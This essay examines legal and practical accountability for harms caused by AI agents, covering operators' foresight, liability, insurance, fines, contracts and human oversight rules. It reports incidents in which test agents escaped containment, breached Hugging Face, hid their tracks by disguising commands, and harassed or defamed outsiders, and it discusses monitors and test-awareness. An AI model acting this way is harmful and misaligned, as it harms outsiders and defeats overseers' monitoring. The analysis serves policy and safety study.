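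By 27 June at the latest, some of the company's staff could foresee the kind of harm, because they knew that agents in this test were getting past their limits, even if nobody could predict where the agents would go next. But this knowledge did not reach everyone who needed it. A court would probably treat what employees learned at work as known to the company, but the people deciding on 7 July whether to resume testing knew only what colleagues had told them. Putting the company's name on every agent would not have passed the information from one team to another.

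OpenAI could also have limited the damage without predicting it. Before the incident, it used automated monitors to check the reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

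The estimate about monitors may be too favourable. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it tuned its monitors for the retrospective reviews, and METR did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible response to poor foresight, because the person on call no longer has to judge how bad things might get.

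Reading the records afterwards was expensive too. METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An ordinary operator who wanted to know why an agent had misbehaved could not carry out a similar investigation.

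### Whether the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames the company's poor security practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. His complaint alleges that company officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack.

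OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards since July. Its claim about the industry has some support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases at major developers in which agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or invented results.

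But any lab could foresee a problem that every lab has identified, so OpenAI concedes much of what the state says about the kind of harm when it makes this reply. The reply works better as an argument about care, because if OpenAI took the same precautions as its competitors, it can say that it behaved as a reasonable lab would. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In a 1932 American case about tugboats without radios, the judges held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's position is also weaker because it already had the relevant monitors and was running them on other work.

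No court has ruled on any of this, and the case may not settle what operators must foresee, because California is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices rather than negligence. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, so an order to change practices would matter far more to the company.

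In the same month as the break-in, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a later replay of the scenario, in which telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, though, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This is discouraging for an ordinary operator, because asking an agent what it would do and warning it about outsiders are the two easiest precautions available. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so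 a trial run without incident may not predict how they behave in real use.

Both operators were publicly identifiable experts, yet they failed to anticipate what their agents would do to outsiders. However, both had deliberately removed safeguards and asked their agents to hack, which few operators do. Both also published what went wrong, which an anonymous operator probably wouldn't have done, so these two cases can't show that identifiable operators are as careless as anonymous ones.

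### Making agents answer for themselves

Arbel and colleagues conclude that holding humans accountable will not be enough, however well an agent's actions can be traced to them. They call the link from an agent to a human "thin" identity. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Holding Wal-Mart liable may be right if a manager encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it. But a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would be absurd, because the employee knew the plan and could have stopped it without losing anything.

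Arbel and his co-authors argue that the operator of an AI agent is often in the position of the blameless manager. Training gives a model goals that nobody fully observes, much as a puppy punished for making a mess in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. The operator can't reliably predict what the agent will decide, and watching every decision would cancel the benefit of having an agent. They therefore want the law to act on agents directly, which requires "thick" identity, a way to pick out an agent with stable goals so that the right one is penalized.

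The proposed AI-run companies would each own money and computing power, which their AI managers would need in order to pursue their goals. If a company harmed somebody, it would lose some of these resources in damages, so its managers would have a reason to take precautions and to check other agents before giving them authority. Badly run companies would lose their assets and disappear. This arrangement would require AI systems to pursue goals and respond to obstacles, but not to be conscious.

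The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. The agents did respond to consequences, working for days to satisfy a check they expected to face, but they did so largely by trying to conceal what they had done. METR found that agents did extensive research on editing their own transcripts, and that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated they had disguised commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. An AI manager that feared a lawsuit might likewise put more effort into hiding harm than preventing it. Human managers also hide harm, but they have colleagues who can testify about it.

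A penalty also has to fall on something whose goals stay the same. During the attack, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and others adopted goals from messages strangers had posted. It would have been hard to decide which agents to fine. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to produce coherent companies over time. That may well happen, but until then outsiders would bear the harm from incoherent ones.

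An AI-run company with $100 in its account would also be judgment-proof. The law could require each company to hold a minimum amount, but a human owner would have to provide the money and would want some assurance before handing it to an agent. That assurance again depends on what a human can foresee and control. The scheme is most useful where an agent runs a real business for years. It would have made little difference in February, when MJ Rathbun owned nothing that a court could take.

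A few of the agents at OpenAI read the message board, reasoned that the attack was wrong, and refused to take part, without any prospect of a fine. Training had apparently given them a restraint that the others lacked or had overridden, and improving that training is the developer's job rather than the operator's.

### Limits that need no prediction

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl take the opposite view from Arbel and his co-authors. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that existing technical and commercial systems constrain much of what agents could do wrong, and that responsibility should stay with people and companies. A bank can decline a payment above $200 without predicting what an agent will buy. If limits like this work, it matters much less that an operator can't predict every decision an agent makes.

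The total harm an agent can do is at most the number of actions it can take multiplied by the worst that a single action can do. Rate limits reduce the number of actions, while spending caps and restricted permissions reduce the harm each one can do. In the earlier example, a hobbyist's agent wasted $20 of volunteer time with each of 200 submissions, or $4,000 in total. A limit of ten submissions a month would have capped the loss at $200, whatever the code looked like. An agent that can't open network connections beyond its owner's router can't use a defence contractor's network, however many copies of itself it starts.

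Rate limits work badly when one action can do serious damage. One post by MJ Rathbun was enough to harm Shambaugh. The operator could have withheld permission to publish or read every post before it went out, but they would have seen a reason to do so only if they had some idea that posts could hurt people. Operators can therefore set limits without foreseeing the exact act, but they still largely need to foresee the kind of harm. This is still a strong reply to Arbel and colleagues, because a reasonable operator can foresee the kind of harm.

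The limits that operators set also have to work. OpenAI had restricted its agents' internet access, but the agents got around the restriction by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

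Those agents were unusually capable, and their task was to find flaws in software. For most operators, the bigger risk is relying on a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions or in a file the agent can edit. A cap is much safer when an outside service enforces it. A card issuer can refuse a payment, and GitHub can refuse an eleventh submission, even if the agent has concluded that an exception is justified. An operator can set such a cap in a few minutes, and it applies even when they aren't watching the agent.

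Each limit also blocks some useful work. An agent that must wait for approval before it writes to anyone is slow, and operators who find it slow will loosen the restriction, as Anthropic's experienced users did with approvals. Tracing could discourage them from loosening it too far, especially if a court or platform later asked which limits were in place. The settings are recorded, so that question is much easier to answer than whether the operator should have expected a particular attack.

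A time limit would have suited the case of MJ Rathbun, whose operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. If the software had stopped the agent every 24 hours until the operator pressed a button, the attack might still have appeared on the first day. But to keep the agent running after that, the operator would have had to press the button each day, leaving a dated record that a person who knew what the agent had done had chosen to continue.

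## When operators accept the exposure or pass it on

Some operators understand the risk and expect others to trace their agent's actions to them, but they still don't supervise the agent, because the penalty is smaller than their gain or someone else will pay it.

### Paying for the harm and carrying on

Delivery companies in New York behave this way with parking. Their vans have number plates and a company name on the side, so nearly every violation can be traced to the company, but the drivers still double-park because looking for legal spaces would cost more than the tickets. The city runs a programme that reduces fines for companies that give up the right to contest tickets.

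This is a problem only if the payment doesn't cover the harm. Suppose two companies each run an agent that emails potential customers, and each could prevent all harm by spending $300 a month on supervision.

| Each month, without supervision | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | $200 | $1,200 |
| Compensation the company pays | $200 | $200 |
| Harm that outsiders are left with | $0 | $1,000 |

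Both companies save $100 a month by not supervising. Company A's choice is efficient, because it would have to spend $300 to prevent $200 of harm, and the people it harms get their money back. Company B's saving leaves strangers $1,000 worse off, which is cost-shifting. Better tracing could change B's decision, but only if it made B pay for more than a quarter of the harm, up from the current sixth.

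Both companies' accounts would show the same $200 bill, so a regulator who wanted to know which one was shifting costs would have to ask the people who received the emails.

Company A's position is also harder to defend if the $200 is a fine that goes to the government, because a fine gives the company the same incentive as compensation but leaves the victims with their losses. And some harms are hard to price. Shambaugh could reasonably have objected to an operator who planned to defame him and then pay whatever a court thought his reputation was worth.

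Probably few operators make the calculation this explicitly. Most of the lawyers who had to pay over invented citations seem to have been careless rather than calculating, although the median payment of $3,000 is low enough for a busy lawyer to treat as a business expense.

### Operators who cannot pay

Liability does much less to make an operator careful when its agent can do more harm than the operator could pay for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because a court can't collect more than they have.

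Suppose an agent could do $200,000 of harm by wiping a small company's records, and its operator has $5,000. Tracing always identifies the operator, and the court always awards the full amount. The operator chooses among four levels of care, and the cost of each includes the value of their time.

| Care taken over a year | Cost of care | Chance of the accident | Cost of care plus average harm | Cost of care plus the operator's average loss |
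|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 | $100 |
| Limits on permissions, set once | $40 | 1% | $2,040 | $90 |
| Limits and a weekly review of the logs | $600 | 0.4% | $1,400 | $620 |
| Approving every action | $2,400 | 0.1% | $2,600 | $2,405 |

An operator who had to pay the full $200,000 would review the logs every week, because that gives the lowest total, $1,400. An operator with $5,000 would only set the limits. Even a precaution that eliminated the risk would be worth only $100 a year to them, compared with $4,000 to someone who could pay in full. If the court doubled the damages to $400,000, the last column would stay the same.

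In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and care then increases with wealth. The same happens here under strict liability. An operator with less than $4,000 in assets would take no precautions, and an operator would review the logs only if it had more than about $93,000.

Shavell also shows that a negligence rule makes care worthwhile for people with fewer assets, because those who take proper care owe nothing. If the court regarded a weekly review as proper care, anyone with more than $56,000 would do one. But the operator with $5,000 would still save $510 a year by skipping it.

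Cheap agents make this problem more common because they let many more people do far more harm than they can pay for. Accidentally doing $200,000 of harm to other people's businesses used to require something valuable, such as a factory or a lorry, which a court could seize. Old cars are an exception, and most governments make drivers insure them. An agent can run on an old laptop, with a modest monthly bill for model access, and contact thousands of organisations.

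A small bank balance doesn't always make someone judgment-proof. A court can often take part of a person's wages for years, although bankruptcy in the United States usually cancels debts that arise from negligence. A programmer with no savings may also care a lot about keeping an account or a job. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can influence people with no money to lose, but imprisonment is expensive and would be far out of proportion to most cases of neglecting an agent.

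### Making operators insure

Operators with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the operator with $5,000 bought cover for the full $200,000, 97.5% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

The law could make insurance compulsory. An insurer that could see how much care each operator took would charge about $800 a year to someone who reviewed the logs every week and $2,000 to someone who only set limits. The operator would then face the same costs as someone who could pay for the whole harm. The operator would either review the logs, at a total cost of $1,400, or give up the agent if it was worth less than that to them.

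Insurance can also make people less careful. If the insurer charged everyone the same because it couldn't observe their care, a fully insured operator would have nothing to gain from precautions. The operator with $5,000 wouldn't even spend $40 on limits. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

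An insurer could check an agent's spending caps and permissions fairly easily, because the software records them, but it would be much harder to check whether anybody had really read the logs. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably improve how operators configure their agents more than how closely they watch them. Insurers would also have to be willing to sell it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI.

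A simpler rule would require every operator to have a minimum amount of money. Shavell objects that this excludes people who could pay for the average harm of their activity but not for the worst case. In the example, a minimum of $200,000 would stop most students from running an agent, even if they reviewed its logs every week and the average harm was only $800 a year.

### When a fine becomes a price

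A penalty that operators can easily afford may even make them less careful. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for coming more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four centres never had one.

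Their weekly counts give these averages:

| Period | Late pick-ups per centre each week, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per centre each week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups dipped to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, then more than doubled. They stayed high after the centres ended the fine.

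Late parents were identifiable even before the fine, because they had to collect the child from a teacher and the centres commonly wrote down their names. Lateness increased after the centres added the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The parents' contract didn't specify what would happen if they came late, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as exclude their child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

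The two explanations lead to different advice for a platform that wants to charge operators a few dollars for each bad submission. If the problem is what operators infer from the charge, the platform can warn them that repeat offenders will also lose their accounts. If the problem is that paying removes their guilt, that warning may frighten operators but won't restore their sense of duty, and neither will abolishing the charge.

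Econlib quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who complained about the study that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks and arranged for Rubinstein to question the managers by phone (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). Late pick-ups again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before, so the fine seems to have mainly reduced restraint among people who had little to begin with.

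By contrast, American survey respondents who were asked to imagine the day-care situation said that a fine would make them less likely to be late. They returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. However, people may not predict well how they would behave in a situation they are only imagining.

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, provides stronger contrary evidence. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin found that late pick-ups fell significantly in the year after the town introduced fines at its leisure centres. The town consulted parents first, set fines that rose with the delay and with family income, and could exclude a child whose parents kept coming late. Parents therefore had no reason to think that a small payment would be the only consequence. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

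The danger is greatest when the charge is small and flat and seems to be the only consequence. It arises only if the operator feels a sense of duty that the charge can displace. Parents faced the teacher they had kept waiting, whereas an operator may never meet the people whose time the agent wastes. Someone who has contributed to an open-source project for years has more of that sense of duty to lose than a stranger who tries out an agent over a weekend.

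### Moving the loss by contract

Companies that sell or use agents can agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. Vendors' standard terms often limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. They may also include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse the vendor for claims by outsiders.

Suppose a customer pays $1,200 a year for an agent under such terms, and a fault in the vendor's software causes the agent to do $50,000 of harm to a stranger. The stranger didn't sign the contract, so it can't take away any claim they have against either company. But if the vendor pays the stranger, it can demand the $50,000 from the customer. If the customer pays, it can recover at most $1,200 from the vendor. Either way, the customer bears nearly all of the loss from a fault it couldn't fix, and the vendor has less reason to look for other faults.

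An indemnity from the vendor to the customer could cause the opposite problem by letting the customer neglect supervision at the vendor's expense. These contracts do the least damage when they assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms or go without the agent.

An indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. If a customer has only $5,000 and courts hold the vendor liable for harm the customer's agent causes, the vendor can recover no more than $5,000 from the customer. That gives the vendor a reason to limit what such customers' agents can do.

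Law firms are advising clients to settle these questions early. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that contracts with agent suppliers cover liability, security, logging and how quickly the supplier must report an incident. Baker McKenzie says companies can still dispute their shares of fault under California's AB 316, so they benefit from documenting who was responsible for what. Senator Warner's bill would restrict this bargaining by giving agent providers duties of care to their users that no contract could waive.

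### Subsidiaries with nothing to take

A company can also limit its losses by giving its agents to a subsidiary that owns very little. New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966). A taxi owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required. When one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the court held that the owner wasn't personally liable merely because he had split up the business.

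Everyone in that case knew who owned the cabs. An identity system would face the same problem if a company put each of its agents in a separate subsidiary. Unlike a straw principal, the subsidiary would run the agent, so the credential would be accurate. The victim still couldn't collect more than the subsidiary had, even knowing who owned it.

Courts sometimes disregard the separation and hold the owner liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually want evidence of abuse, such as the owner treating the company's money as their own. Shavell argues that extending liability this way reduces risk to the degree that the party made liable has assets and can control the injurer's actions. A parent company that writes its agents' instructions and sets their permissions has that control.

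Arbel and colleagues would apply a similar test to the human owners of the AI-run companies they describe, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

### The employee whose name is on the agent

If a rule requires a company to name a person for each agent, the company may choose someone who has no control over the agent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest person similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

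One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, but the panel's design had made those mistakes much more likely.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear-cut case. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her as she crossed a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of drivers. The company had cut the crew of each car from two to one and disabled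 the car's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving.

Vasquez could at least brake the car. Suppose a company registers a customer service employee as the person responsible for an agent, but the engineers set its permissions and only the head of sales can switch it off. The employee might lose their job over what the agent does, so they would have strong reason to supervise it. But their supervision wouldn't lower the chance of harm in the deterrence formula, so no penalty on the employee could make the agent safer. Registering the employee also gives the head of sales someone else to blame.

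### Oversight that nobody can carry out

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies that called for humans to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm's advice is wrong. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem legitimate without making them safe, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

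Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

The same thing could happen with agents. If an agent sends 10,000 messages a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reading a day's messages would take 83 hours. A platform might still admit the agent because its credential names a responsible human, and recipients might assume somebody has checked the messages.

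Green's criticism applies less to narrow checks. A person can read a blog post before an agent publishes it, and can judge whether it insults somebody far more easily than whether a defendant's risk score is accurate. Human review should be more useful when a company reserves it for a few important actions that a reviewer can understand.

### Giving the named person power to stop the agent

A company can avoid creating a scapegoat by remaining liable itself and giving the named person the authority and time to intervene. British banking works roughly this way. Since 2016, banks have had to assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps.

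In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised its supplier, a company in the same corporate group. The bank remained responsible for the work it had outsourced. Abarca, unlike the customer service employee, was senior enough to demand better evidence that the supplier was ready.

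The European Union's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and those people must be able to stop the systems. But the EU has delayed these duties, and many agents are not covered.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A business can avoid the rules by involving a person in the decision, but not one who merely clicks "approve". The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These rules wouldn't apply to an agent that submits code or writes about a stranger.

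Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published more specific advice on agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance for organisations rather than law, according to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies and added a case study on OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun.

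The framework divides responsibility by what people control. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and what data they can reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set the basic protections. Employees who use the agents have to complete training, follow the organisation's policies and report faults. Under this division, an employee wouldn't answer for permissions that somebody else chose.

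An agent's identity may still lead only to a group rather than a named person. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the January version of Singapore's framework ties each agent to a human user or a department that authorises its actions. If the credential names a department, everyone in it can assume that a colleague is watching the agent.

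IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval for the actions that matter most, such as making payments, permanently deleting data or sending communications. Requests for approval should be short and explain the risk, and for high-risk actions the reviewer may have to give a written reason before deciding. If the system can't reach the reviewer, it should refuse the action by default.

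The framework also recommends measuring whether reviewers are paying attention. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. But a low rejection rate, like the 93% approval rate in Claude Code, could mean either that the agent is performing well or that the reviewers are doing a poor job.

Planting some harmful requests among the real ones would be a better test. Airport security uses this method when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Planting requests would also provide the evidence Green wants, because an organisation could compare how many its reviewers caught before and after it gave them more time or training.

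One of the framework's examples still leaves a lot of responsibility with the final user. PwC Singapore uses three agents that draft sections of internal reports in seconds. Separate teams are responsible for deciding whether the use is appropriate, assessing the risks and building the system. The staff who use the drafts must check them for accuracy and completeness before relying on them. An expert with an afternoon can reasonably do this, but if managers expect the report in ten minutes because the draft took seconds, the expert will answer for mistakes they had no time to find.

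Authority over single actions also differs from authority over the whole agent. In one arrangement the framework describes, a person can pause the agent or take over its work at any time. In another, the person only observes the agent, and the organisation may audit its actions later. An observer who sees the agent attack a stranger would have to find somebody else to stop it.

A registry could require companies to name a person who can suspend the agent without anyone's permission, and could test this by phoning that person unannounced and timing how long the agent takes to stop. If the agent didn't stop, the registry could penalise the company rather than the named person.
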